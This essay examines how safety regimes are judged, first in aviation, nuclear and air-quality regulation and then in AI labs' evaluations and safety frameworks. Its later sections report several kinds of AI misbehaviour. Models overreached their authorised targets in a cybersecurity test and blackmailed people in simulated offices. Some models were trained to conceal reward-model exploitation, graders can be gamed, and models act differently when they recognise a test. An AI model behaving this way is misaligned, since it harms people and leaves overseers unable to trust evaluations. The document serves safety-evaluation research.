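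The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) covertly tested whole checkpoints at eight airports. It found failures in technology, procedures and staff judgement, and some layers of security were "simply missing". Testing each layer separately would not have revealed the missing ones. In November 2015, after three of the office's audits, TSA changed Managed Inclusion and its advance risk assessments. According to GAO, the changes reduced the number of people who received quicker screening by 20%.

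### Calculating the risk of an accident that has not happened

A risk model estimates the frequency of a rare accident from the frequencies of the smaller faults that would have to combine to cause it. The analyst multiplies probabilities where several things must all fail, and adds them where any one failure is enough.

Suppose that a nuclear plant loses its outside power once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and the reactor core is damaged if neither starts. The frequency of core damage by this route is

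0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002 a year

or once in 50,000 years. The analyst then adds the frequencies of all the other routes. If a new maintenance regime doubled each generator's failure rate to one in 25, this risk would quadruple, to once in 12,500 years. Nobody could learn that by counting meltdowns, but about 600 test starts would probably reveal the doubling. This is the main attraction of such models, and the approval of longer test intervals for nuclear equipment relied on one.

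The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently. If one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, core damage by this route would occur about once in 15,000 years instead of once in 50,000. Whether the failures are independent therefore affects the result almost as much as the doubling of the failure rate.

A model's risk estimate also excludes any accidents its makers left out. In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compared its simplified risk worksheets with the plants' own fuller models. *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (Travers, 2000) reported that the worksheets sometimes underestimated the risk because they omitted accidents that begin with a loss of control power or cooling water. The worksheets also omitted external events, such as earthquakes. The NRC could find these gaps because fuller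 models existed, but nobody has a more complete model for checking those.

Travers argued that a model at least sets out its main assumptions, so inspectors and the public can challenge them and see how much the answer depends on each. That is an advantage over an expert's unexplained opinion. But the failure rates in a model come largely from testing and inspection, so a regulator who uses the model to justify fewer tests and inspections will have less data to correct it.

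### Judging the process

The third substitute is to ask whether a regime works as its designers intended, without waiting to see whether it prevents accidents. The NRC did this in 1999, when it wanted to replace an assessment system that critics considered subjective and inconsistent. Under the new regime, the Reactor Oversight Process, plants report numerical performance indicators and inspectors carry out a fixed programme of baseline inspections. Each result gets a colour, with green for very low risk, white for low to moderate risk and further colours for anything worse. A published table, the action matrix, then determines how the NRC responds.

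NRC (1999) set out a pilot with success criteria before it began. The pilot ran from May to November 1999 and covered 13 plants at nine sites, according to NRC's *Pilot Program*. A panel of 13 people judged the results. Six worked for the NRC and five for the nuclear industry, while the other two came from the State of Illinois and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. Their report, which Gillespie, in *Comments on Revised Reactor Oversight Process*, passed on to the NRC's managers, gives a conclusion on each of 20 criteria. These are five of them:

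| Question | Standard set in advance | Panel's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Do plants report their indicators accurately? | Each indicator accurate at 8 of 9 sites | Not met |
| Are the inspection procedures clear? | Hours spent within 25% of the average at 8 of 9 sites | Not met |
| Do findings get the right colour? | At least 95% correct | Met |
| Does the regime need fewer NRC resources? | Less inspection effort than before | Too little data |
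| Do the inspections cover what matters? | No examples of important risks left out | Too early to say |

The panel found ten criteria met and four not met. It had too little data to judge four others and did not evaluate the remaining two. The NRC had said that failing a criterion would indicate a potential problem to address before national use. The panel still recommended going ahead after some repairs, and said that unclear procedures need not delay the change.

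Most of the criteria tested whether the NRC and the plants could run the regime punctually and consistently, and very few tested whether it would find dangerous problems. On this, the panel noted that no significant risk had come to light that the inspections had failed to address. But the record covered only 13 plants for six months, or 6.5 plant-years. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, it is consistent with one missed problem per plant about every two years, even if every missed problem eventually came to light.

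The pilot also had few serious problems. It used only the two mildest columns of the action matrix and never exercised the procedures for responding to an accident, so the staff tried those procedures on paper with events from other plants. Some regional staff doubted that the regime would reveal a decline in safety early enough. Travers replied that he expected their concern to ease with experience.

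*Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2000) records that the Commission approved national use in March 2000 and abolished the old assessments. In a second memorandum that May, Vietti-Cook relayed the Commission's view that full use would "inevitably reveal issues" that the pilot had not exposed. The pilot provided good evidence that the new regime was workable and more predictable, but very little about whether it protected people as well as the old one.

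### Cutting nuclear inspections in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the NRC told its inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks each procedure allows, instead of aiming for the average as before. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) then proposed merging or shrinking many of the procedures. Together with the 2025 change and separate cuts to security inspections, these proposals would reduce direct inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Inspection hours for emergency preparedness would fall by 56%. Every plant would keep at least two resident inspectors.

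King's case rests on 25 years of improving results. Events that could have led to core damage, which the NRC calls precursors, fell by about 60%. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the regime's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Both are sensible substitutes for counting meltdowns, because they happen often enough to show a trend. The number of emergency shutdowns also does not depend on how hard inspectors look.

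But all of these improvements happened while inspectors were spending about 2,000 hours a year at each site, so they are evidence that plants do well with that much inspection, not with 38% less. King attributes the improvement to better equipment and maintenance, and acknowledges that the trends can't be used to calculate exactly how many hours are needed. The paper also lists drawbacks, including that inspectors may miss some hidden faults and be slower to notice the early causes of declining safety. An NRC employee told Nilsen (2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*) that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

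The Commission approved the changes with amendments on 25 March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). King had proposed cutting engineering inspections from an average of 280 hours a year to 175, but the Commission chose 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year. King had also wanted to abolish a separate team inspection of how plants find and correct their own problems. The Commission kept it but made it smaller and less frequent. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) still gives the total reduction as 38%.

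It will be hard to tell whether these cuts do harm. The NRC is also raising the threshold for documenting a finding, so a fault that reduces a safety margin without disabling any equipment will usually no longer count. The number of green findings will therefore fall even if the plants don't improve. The Commission suspended a review of the previous engineering inspections, which was due after January 2027, and ordered a review of their replacement instead. A wider assessment should be finished in December 2028. The Commission said inspections could be readjusted after "a significant decline in safety performance", but it set no figure for this, so there is no reversion trigger like the one in the railway waiver. The NRC could set a trigger now based on precursors and emergency shutdowns, since the new threshold doesn't affect how it counts them.

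In April 2026 the Commission also approved a security inspection programme that uses about half the previous resources, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Until now, the NRC has led mock attacks on the plants, which are a form of seeded test. By 2028, the plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). A plant that designs its own mock attack has a reason to choose one that its guards can defeat, so good results after 2028 will be weaker evidence than earlier ones.

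### Clean air one day in six

A predictable schedule can weaken a regime's deterrent effect, even if its instruments work well. The filter samplers that measure particles in American air are expensive to run, so EPA lets many sites use them only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the air should have been equally clean on both.

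The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, a small gap about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when the same county's air had recently been good. Zou found no such gap around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared at sites after their one-in-six-day monitors closed, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The satellite passes only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., so the gap over a full day could be larger or smaller.

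Local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions, because a county that breaks the limit faces penalties. On monitored days, officials across 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. Local governments could also avoid a bad reading by switching the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local governments forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters that fitted this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

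### Equal detection, weaker deterrence

Two regimes can use the same instrument equally often and still have very different effects. Suppose a factory saves $1,000 a day by turning off its filters and pays a $10,000 fine if a monitor catches it. Both regimes check the factory on 61 days a year, but one chooses the days at random and the other publishes them in advance.

| | Random days | Published days |
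|---|---|---|
| Days checked | 61 | 61 |
| Expected fine for each day with the filters off | about $1,670 | $0 on unchecked days |
| Days with the filters off | 0 | 304 |
| Violations found | 0 | 0 |

A factory that cares only about money keeps its filters on all year if checks are random, but turns them off on the 304 unchecked days if the schedule is published. The checks find no violations under either regime, so a regulator who compared the findings would conclude that the regimes perform equally well. A seeded test would not distinguish them either, because both would detect a release planted on a checked day.

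A regulator can test whether firms behave better when they expect a visit by keeping the published schedule and adding some unannounced visits on random days. If scheduled checks find violations 2% of the time and surprise checks 6%, firms probably do. With 500 checks of each kind, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Zou reports that EPA considered random monitoring but adopted a fixed cycle because a random one would have cost more to administer. A small random sample would avoid most of that cost.

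The same method can compare an old regime with a new one. The regulator makes surprise checks at some sites under each regime, ideally choosing the sites for each regime at random, and uses the same inspectors and instrument throughout. If violations are more common at the sites under the new regime, that regime is deterring fewer of them, however well its own instruments perform. Surprise checks also deter violations, so the regulator has to make them equally often under both regimes, and rarely enough that firms respond mainly to the regime itself.

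## How can an AI lab's new safety test be compared with the old one?

An AI lab often introduces a new safety test, or "eval" (short for evaluation), along with a new model. If last year's model misbehaved in 8% of the old test's scenarios and this year's misbehaves in 5% of the new test's, the model may have become safer or the test may have become easier. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

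AI labs have one advantage over railways. A lab can store an old model, which doesn't wear out, and run it through a test written a year later, while nobody can go back and inspect last year's track. The lab can therefore make part of the comparison that a railway can't. The comparison is still incomplete because labs also use their tests to decide what to fix during training. A model developed under the new test differs from the one the lab would have built under the old test. Running the old test on it shows which of its problems that test would have detected, but not which problems the lab would have fixed during training if it had still been using the old test.

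### Running both models on both tests

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a guide to a public collection of AI tests, uses MLE-bench as an example, which tests models on problems from machine-learning competitions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3 of the test, and its newer GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4. But version 4 raised a time limit to six minutes, so the extra time could explain some or all of the improvement.

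A lab can run the older model on the new version of the test, which is called backfilling. It can also freeze the old version and run the newer model on that. Doing both gives the lab four scores, one for each model on each version. The guide's figures, which are only illustrative, show what each score adds.

| | Old test (version 3) | New test (version 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (GPT-4o) | 90.9%. The original baseline. | 92.0%, from backfilling. The new test adds 1.1 points to the old model's score. |
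| New model (GPT-5) | 94.0%, from the frozen test. The new model is 3.1 points better on the old test. | 95.5%. The new model is 3.5 points better on the new test. |

GPT-5's original score is 4.6 points higher than the earlier model's, but the two scores come from different tests. The backfilled score, from running the earlier model on the new test, shows that 1.1 points of the gain come from the test and 3.5 from the model. Running GPT-5 on the frozen old test shows whether the new test affects both models alike. The new test adds 1.1 points to the earlier model's score and 1.5 to GPT-5's, so the two tests show nearly the same difference between the models. If it added 1 point to one score and 20 to the other, no fixed correction could convert old scores into new ones.

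Scores can also differ by chance, so the guide advises readers to treat differences within about two standard errors as noise. The standard errors of the two version 4 scores are 6.0 and 4.4 points, so a difference of 3.5 points counts as noise by this rule.

Inspect Evals gives each test a version made of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, for example a new time limit, prompt, dataset or scoring rule. The letter changes when only the commands for running the test are different. A score from 3-A therefore shouldn't be compared directly with one from 4-B. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars, similarly marks ratings from different eras as not comparable.

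A frozen test keeps its bugs and may become too easy, and its questions may have leaked into the newer model's training data. Backfilling new-test results for older models is expensive if there are many of them, and it requires that they still run.

### METR's change of tasks

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised 53 others (METR, 2026). It also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the AI Security Institute developed.

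METR had estimates for 33 models under the old method and re-measured 14 of them. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed major changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. METR tested two models on the new tasks with the old software before their developers retired them.

The changes affected models differently. The estimated time horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Recent progress looks faster under the new estimates, which show time horizons since 2023 doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. An analyst who had only the old scores for the oldest models and the new scores for the newest ones could have mistaken part of the effect of the changes for progress.

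To separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software, METR also ran three models in all four combinations. These are their time horizons in minutes:

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The choice of software hardly matters on the new tasks, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria on the old ones. The estimates are imprecise (the 119-minute estimate for o3 has a 95% interval of 73 to 201 minutes), but they support METR's conclusion that the software accounts for only a small share of the changes. Few other organisations have published a comparison this thorough.

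A score can also change when nobody reruns anything. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026 the calculation mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β, which flattened the curves. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so their curves extend towards the edge of the data, where a flatter curve tends to cross 50% later. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. Because METR had kept the results of past attempts, it could recalculate the horizons without testing the models again.

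The choice of tasks matters even more for the strongest models. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7, although the time horizons of most models changed by only 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now shows the old and new versions of the measure side by side.

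### The same model in two harnesses

A harness is the software, tools and settings through which a tester runs an AI model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, which uses OpenAI features designed to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

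ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own features. The gap between the scores also depends on other settings. With reasoning effort set to low, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other.

The comparison that spread online was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistaken comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol but 37 points smaller than the one that spread. OpenAI had also tested Sol with the extra features in July, and its *How enabling two settings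 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed a threefold rise to them. If they tripled the 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23%.

A lab that tests for dangerous abilities should care most about what a model can do with good tools, since a determined user will supply them. A weak harness therefore makes such a test less sensitive. If a lab tests its old model in a strong harness and its new one in a weak harness, the new model may stay below a danger threshold that it would have crossed in the strong one.

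AI companies have made less visible changes to the way they run SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning back on and averaged the score over 25 attempts, up from five for Opus 4.5. OpenAI used a subset of 477 problems for o3-mini and later models, until it stopped using the benchmark.

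Some of these changes are harmless, such as averaging more attempts, which makes a score less noisy but doesn't push it up or down. Tools and reasoning change what the model can do, so only rerunning the test can show their effect. The effect of leaving out problems can be bounded without a rerun. If a model solves 350 of OpenAI's 477 problems, it scores 73.4%. On all 500 it would score between 70.0%, if it failed the other 23, and 74.6%, if it solved them all. Readers could learn little of this from a version number for the problems alone, because most of the changes were to how the labs ran them.

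### Old and new safety tests

These tests all measure capability. Safety tests, as Anthropic uses the term, measure a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and labs have published fewer comparisons of old and new ones.

OpenAI ran one new safety test on an older model. During the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, its models had become focused on solving a cybersecurity test and tried to get information about how the test worked. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

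Because both models were given the same test, the comparison is much better evidence than Astra's score alone would be. A score of 0% in 100 attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%. The test also came from a failure that OpenAI already knew about. Models from around that time are likely to do badly on such a test, and a lab will have tried hardest to fix that behaviour in the next model. The improvement on other kinds of overreach may therefore be smaller. OpenAI could show whether it is by publishing both models' scores on its earlier tests.

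Anthropic's work on blackmail shows that a lab can miss worrying behaviour if it keeps running the same safety test. The company had found models taking harmful actions in simulated offices where they had the chance to blackmail someone. It has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios. But when it invented new settings in which an AI agent could plausibly do harm, it still found worrying behaviour in the models it tested.

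Cisco, which sells security products and so has some interest in finding weaknesses, came closest to parallel running. It attacked the same group of models with single messages and with longer conversations. Depending on the model, 2% to 65% of the single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 8% to 88% of the conversations. The models also ranked in a different order under the two methods, so a lab that replaced one with the other could not convert its old results by adding a constant.

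Anthropic argues in its November paper for testing models with conversations, because users often extract harmful information gradually. In one of the paper's examples, described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as a search for a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. No single question looks harmful, but together they show that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

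If one inappropriate reply fails a whole conversation, the failure rate rises even if the model is no worse. Suppose a model gives an inappropriate reply 2% of the time, independently of what came before. It fails 2% of single-message tests and 18% of ten-reply conversations. Conversations also develop differently each time, so the old and new models don't face the same questions. To compensate, the lab needs more conversations and should run both models with the same simulated user.

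The paper also criticises refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide can score well without directing anyone to help. If a lab replaces refusal rates with a measure of good responses, a model's score may fall because the old test rewarded unhelpful refusals. Two tests of refusal may also measure different things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and found that no single underlying tendency could explain which requests models refused.

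Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that small choices can change results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and what order the answers appear in. Labs also keep adding tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes new and harder tests of the model's safeguards. No lab seems to have published all four scores, for both models on both versions of the test, when it replaced a safety test.

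An outside organisation could keep the old test and continue running it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, so labs can give outside organisations access for safety testing.

### Models with planted flaws

Even with all four scores, a lab can't tell which test is better at finding dangerous models, because both tests may miss the same flaws. Labs can measure sensitivity with the AI version of a seeded test, in which they train flaws into models on purpose and see whether each test finds them.

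In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested audits on a model with a known flaw. They trained it to exploit errors in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data, which suggests that an audit through ordinary conversation alone is less sensitive. But three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, and the teams audited only one flawed model, so the result is weak evidence of how often such audits work.

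*AuditBench* (2026) went further, with 56 models that each had one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Investigators' success depended heavily on how developers had trained the models to have these behaviours. Flaws learned from written documents were easier to find than those learned from examples of the behaviour itself. An estimate of a test's sensitivity therefore applies only to flaws made in a similar way, and flaws that arise naturally may be harder or easier to find.

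A lab that wanted to replace a test could run the old and new versions on the same set of flawed models. Suppose it trains 40 models, each with a different flaw. The old test exposes 24 of the flaws and the new one exposes 30, including 22 that both expose, so 8 are found only by the new test and 2 only by the old. If the tests were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 11% of the time, so the lab couldn't yet claim an improvement. The lab should also run both tests on models without planted flaws, to count false alarms.

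Training models with different kinds of flaws would help more than training more models with the same flaw. If a test misses one model that flatters its users, it will probably miss ten others trained the same way. Labs can also use past failures that a good test should catch. Business Standard reports that OpenAI tests its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents.

### When an AI grader replaces people

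A safety test needs a grader to judge whether each of the model's answers is harmful. Labs increasingly use another AI model as the grader, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. The grader is part of the test, so replacing human graders with AI ones changes the regime even if every question stays the same.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) shows how to check an AI grader. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to decide whether AI agents had broken safety rules in simulated financial tasks. Two people independently labelled 92 of the same decisions, then settled their differences by discussion. They agreed with each other 96.7% of the time before the discussion, and the AI grader agreed with their final labels 89.1% of the time.

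The grader agreed with people less often in the Euphemistic Understatement category than the overall figure suggests. It matched them on only 77.1% of 35 decisions there, and its usual mistake was to miss a violation. If those 35 were among the 92, the percentages imply that 8 of the grader's 10 disagreements came from this category. On the other 57 decisions, it would have agreed with people 96.5% of the time, about as often as the two people agreed with each other. A lab could reasonably use this grader for most categories and keep people for this one. If the lab replaced people everywhere, the recorded rate of violations would fall without any change in the models.

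Calderon and colleagues proposed a general rule in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It asks whether the AI grader would be an acceptable substitute for one of the people. It needs at least three people who label the same sample, and it works like this:

1. Leave out one person, and compare both that person's labels and the AI's with the labels of everyone else.
2. Count how often the AI matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the AI does. Ties count for both.
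3. Test whether the AI's shortfall is smaller than an allowance set in advance.
4. Repeat for each person. The AI passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons.

Suppose three doctors and an AI grader label 100 replies. The AI matches the other two doctors at least as well as Dr A does on 85 replies, and Dr A matches them at least as well as the AI does on 93. The AI is 8 points behind, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. It wins this comparison with an allowance of 20 points, which Calderon and colleagues suggest for expert annotators, but not with an allowance of 10, because the standard error is too large to rule out a gap of that size.

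The allowance works like the margin in a non-inferiority test. Calderon and colleagues make it larger when the AI would replace experts, because that saves more money. This makes sense for labelling film reviews, but in safety tests it gives the AI the most room for error where mistakes may be most dangerous. A lab should set a smaller allowance in those cases and apply the test separately to each serious kind of harm.

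The test is also useful only if people's labels are worth matching. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies and agreed poorly, because some prioritized safety and others prioritized engagement or cultural context. An AI grader could agree with such a group as well as any of its members does and still be unreliable. The lab would first have to decide what counts as a good reply. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends using automated graders to find general trends and keeping expert review as the highest-quality check.

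AI graders also have biases. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that they may favour longer answers or models from their own company, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. A model can learn to exploit these weaknesses if its developer also uses the grader in training. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) notes that checking a grader on a fixed set of answers can't reveal failures that appear only when a model is trained with that grader. The paper proposes a series of checks that ends with people reading answers the grader confidently passed. It also proposes a rule for which checks to repeat when the grader changes.

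Comparing two graders takes less work than comparing two tests, because the lab can have both grade the same stored transcripts. But the lab also has to keep the old grader available. If the old grader was another company's AI model and that company has since retired it, the lab can't use it to score the new model's answers.

### A model that recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer on a new test than it would be in real use, and backfilling doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of the scenarios they take to be real and in 2% of those they recognise as tests. If the newer model recognises tests more often, it will look safer than the older one on the same test.

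| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Recognises 20%, misbehaves in 8.4% | Recognises 30%, misbehaves in 7.6% |
| New model | Recognises 40%, misbehaves in 6.8% | Recognises 60%, misbehaves in 5.2% |

The lab has scores for both models on both tests, and the new model looks safer on each. But in real use, where there is no test for either model to recognise, both would misbehave 10% of the time.

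Newer models do seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic examines transcripts of its safety tests with tools that read a model's internal states, and counts those in which the model treats the situation as a test and this affects a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share as 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to the post, Anthropic described the measure confusingly and gave little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the safety scores. In the example above, they would need the 10% and the 2% as well as the recognition rates.

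It isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it recognizes a test. Anthropic rebuilt one of its own cybersecurity incidents as a simulation and ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through it. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, though still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so awareness may have made them look worse than they would be in real use. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that acts harmfully when it believes it is in a simulation will do real harm if it is mistaken.

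Anthropic's measurements may also miss some cases in which models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states in a heading that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". The company now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a suite of tests that the institute has expanded since November 2025. The institute also measures how often models recognise that they are in a test.

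More realistic tests help, but they are harder to compare with older ones. If a model is less able to recognise the new test as a test, it may misbehave more often than it did on the old one, and the lab could wrongly conclude that the model is worse when the test has improved. Backfilling, or running the new test on the older model, can reveal this because that model's score should get worse too.

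Comparing transcripts where a model recognised the test with those where it didn't would give only a rough estimate of how recognition affects its behaviour, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the ones that tempt it most to misbehave. A better experiment would use two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and assign them at random. If the model misbehaves in 2% of the obvious versions and 6% of the others, recognising the test is making it behave better than it otherwise would. The lab should run the experiment on both the old and the new model, since two models may recognise a test equally often but react to it differently.

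## What must an AI lab show when it changes its safety testing rules?

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its safety framework and stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangers it tracks. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise about what it would do if its safeguards fell short. Running old and new models on old and new tests can't measure the effect of changes like these. Both companies gave reasons for the changes, but neither appears to have published a comparison of what the old and new rules would find or prevent.

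### OpenAI's new list of dangers

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, changed which dangers the company tests for, when it tests, and how intensively.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
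| Ratings | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | At a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts justify it |
| Fine-tuning for misuse before a test | Yes, for each kind of misuse | Given as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release |

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow task, which can bring out abilities that ordinary conversation would not.

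Under its old rules, OpenAI rated GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Medium for persuasion, meaning the ability to change what people believe or do, and Low for everything else. The new framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, the ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would rely instead on its usage policies, which ban political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

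OpenAI's argument for replacing persuasion tests with investigations of misuse is reasonable as a matter of priorities. Propaganda rarely kills thousands of people at once, and a test before release reveals little about who will use a model or for what. But the argument includes no evidence that investigations catch what the tests would have caught, and investigations can only begin once people are using the model. OpenAI could have run both for a year and reported whether the persuasion scores predicted the misuse it later found.

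The framework includes a log of 12 key changes, several of which look like improvements. For example, OpenAI stopped judging its safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, which it called a flawed approach. It also began research on sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a test than it would in real use. But the log omits the end of testing at every doubling of effective compute, and its only description of the new approach to drawing out a model's abilities is "more detail". A reader who relied only on the log would not learn that testing during training had become less frequent, or that OpenAI had narrowed its promise to fine-tune models before testing them.

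OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium ratings because they had played no part in its decisions. But a move from Low to Medium gave the public an early warning, much as minor events do for nuclear regulators.

### Days of testing instead of months

In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. In the new framework, OpenAI also says that advances in training let it release better models more often, so it needs tests that can keep up.

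A shorter test can be as good as a longer one, because software can run thousands of tasks in an afternoon. Under its framework, OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model. Slower "deep dives", such as probing by experts or laboratory studies, are meant to check whether the automated results are right. If a model scores below the preset thresholds on the automated tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action.

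OpenAI says it invests in evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another word for sensitivity. The framework gives no figure for either. A convincing figure would be hard to get, because few models have had the dangerous capabilities the tests look for. If experts had found a dangerous capability in five models and the automated tests had flagged all five, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 55%.

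Models that pass the automated tests are a bigger problem. The framework doesn't require a deep dive on them, so OpenAI may not learn what experts would have found. It could give a full expert study to a few passing models chosen at random. If ten such studies found nothing, up to 26% of passing models could still be dangerous, so the evidence would be weak but still useful. Running the automated tests on models with planted flaws could provide more evidence.

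### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. As of April 2026, Anthropic's page on the policy describes a comprehensive rewrite built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from the company's models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

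The company kept testing for dangerous capabilities, so its tests may be as sensitive as before. But the consequence of a bad result changed, and weaker action on the same findings can leave people less protected.

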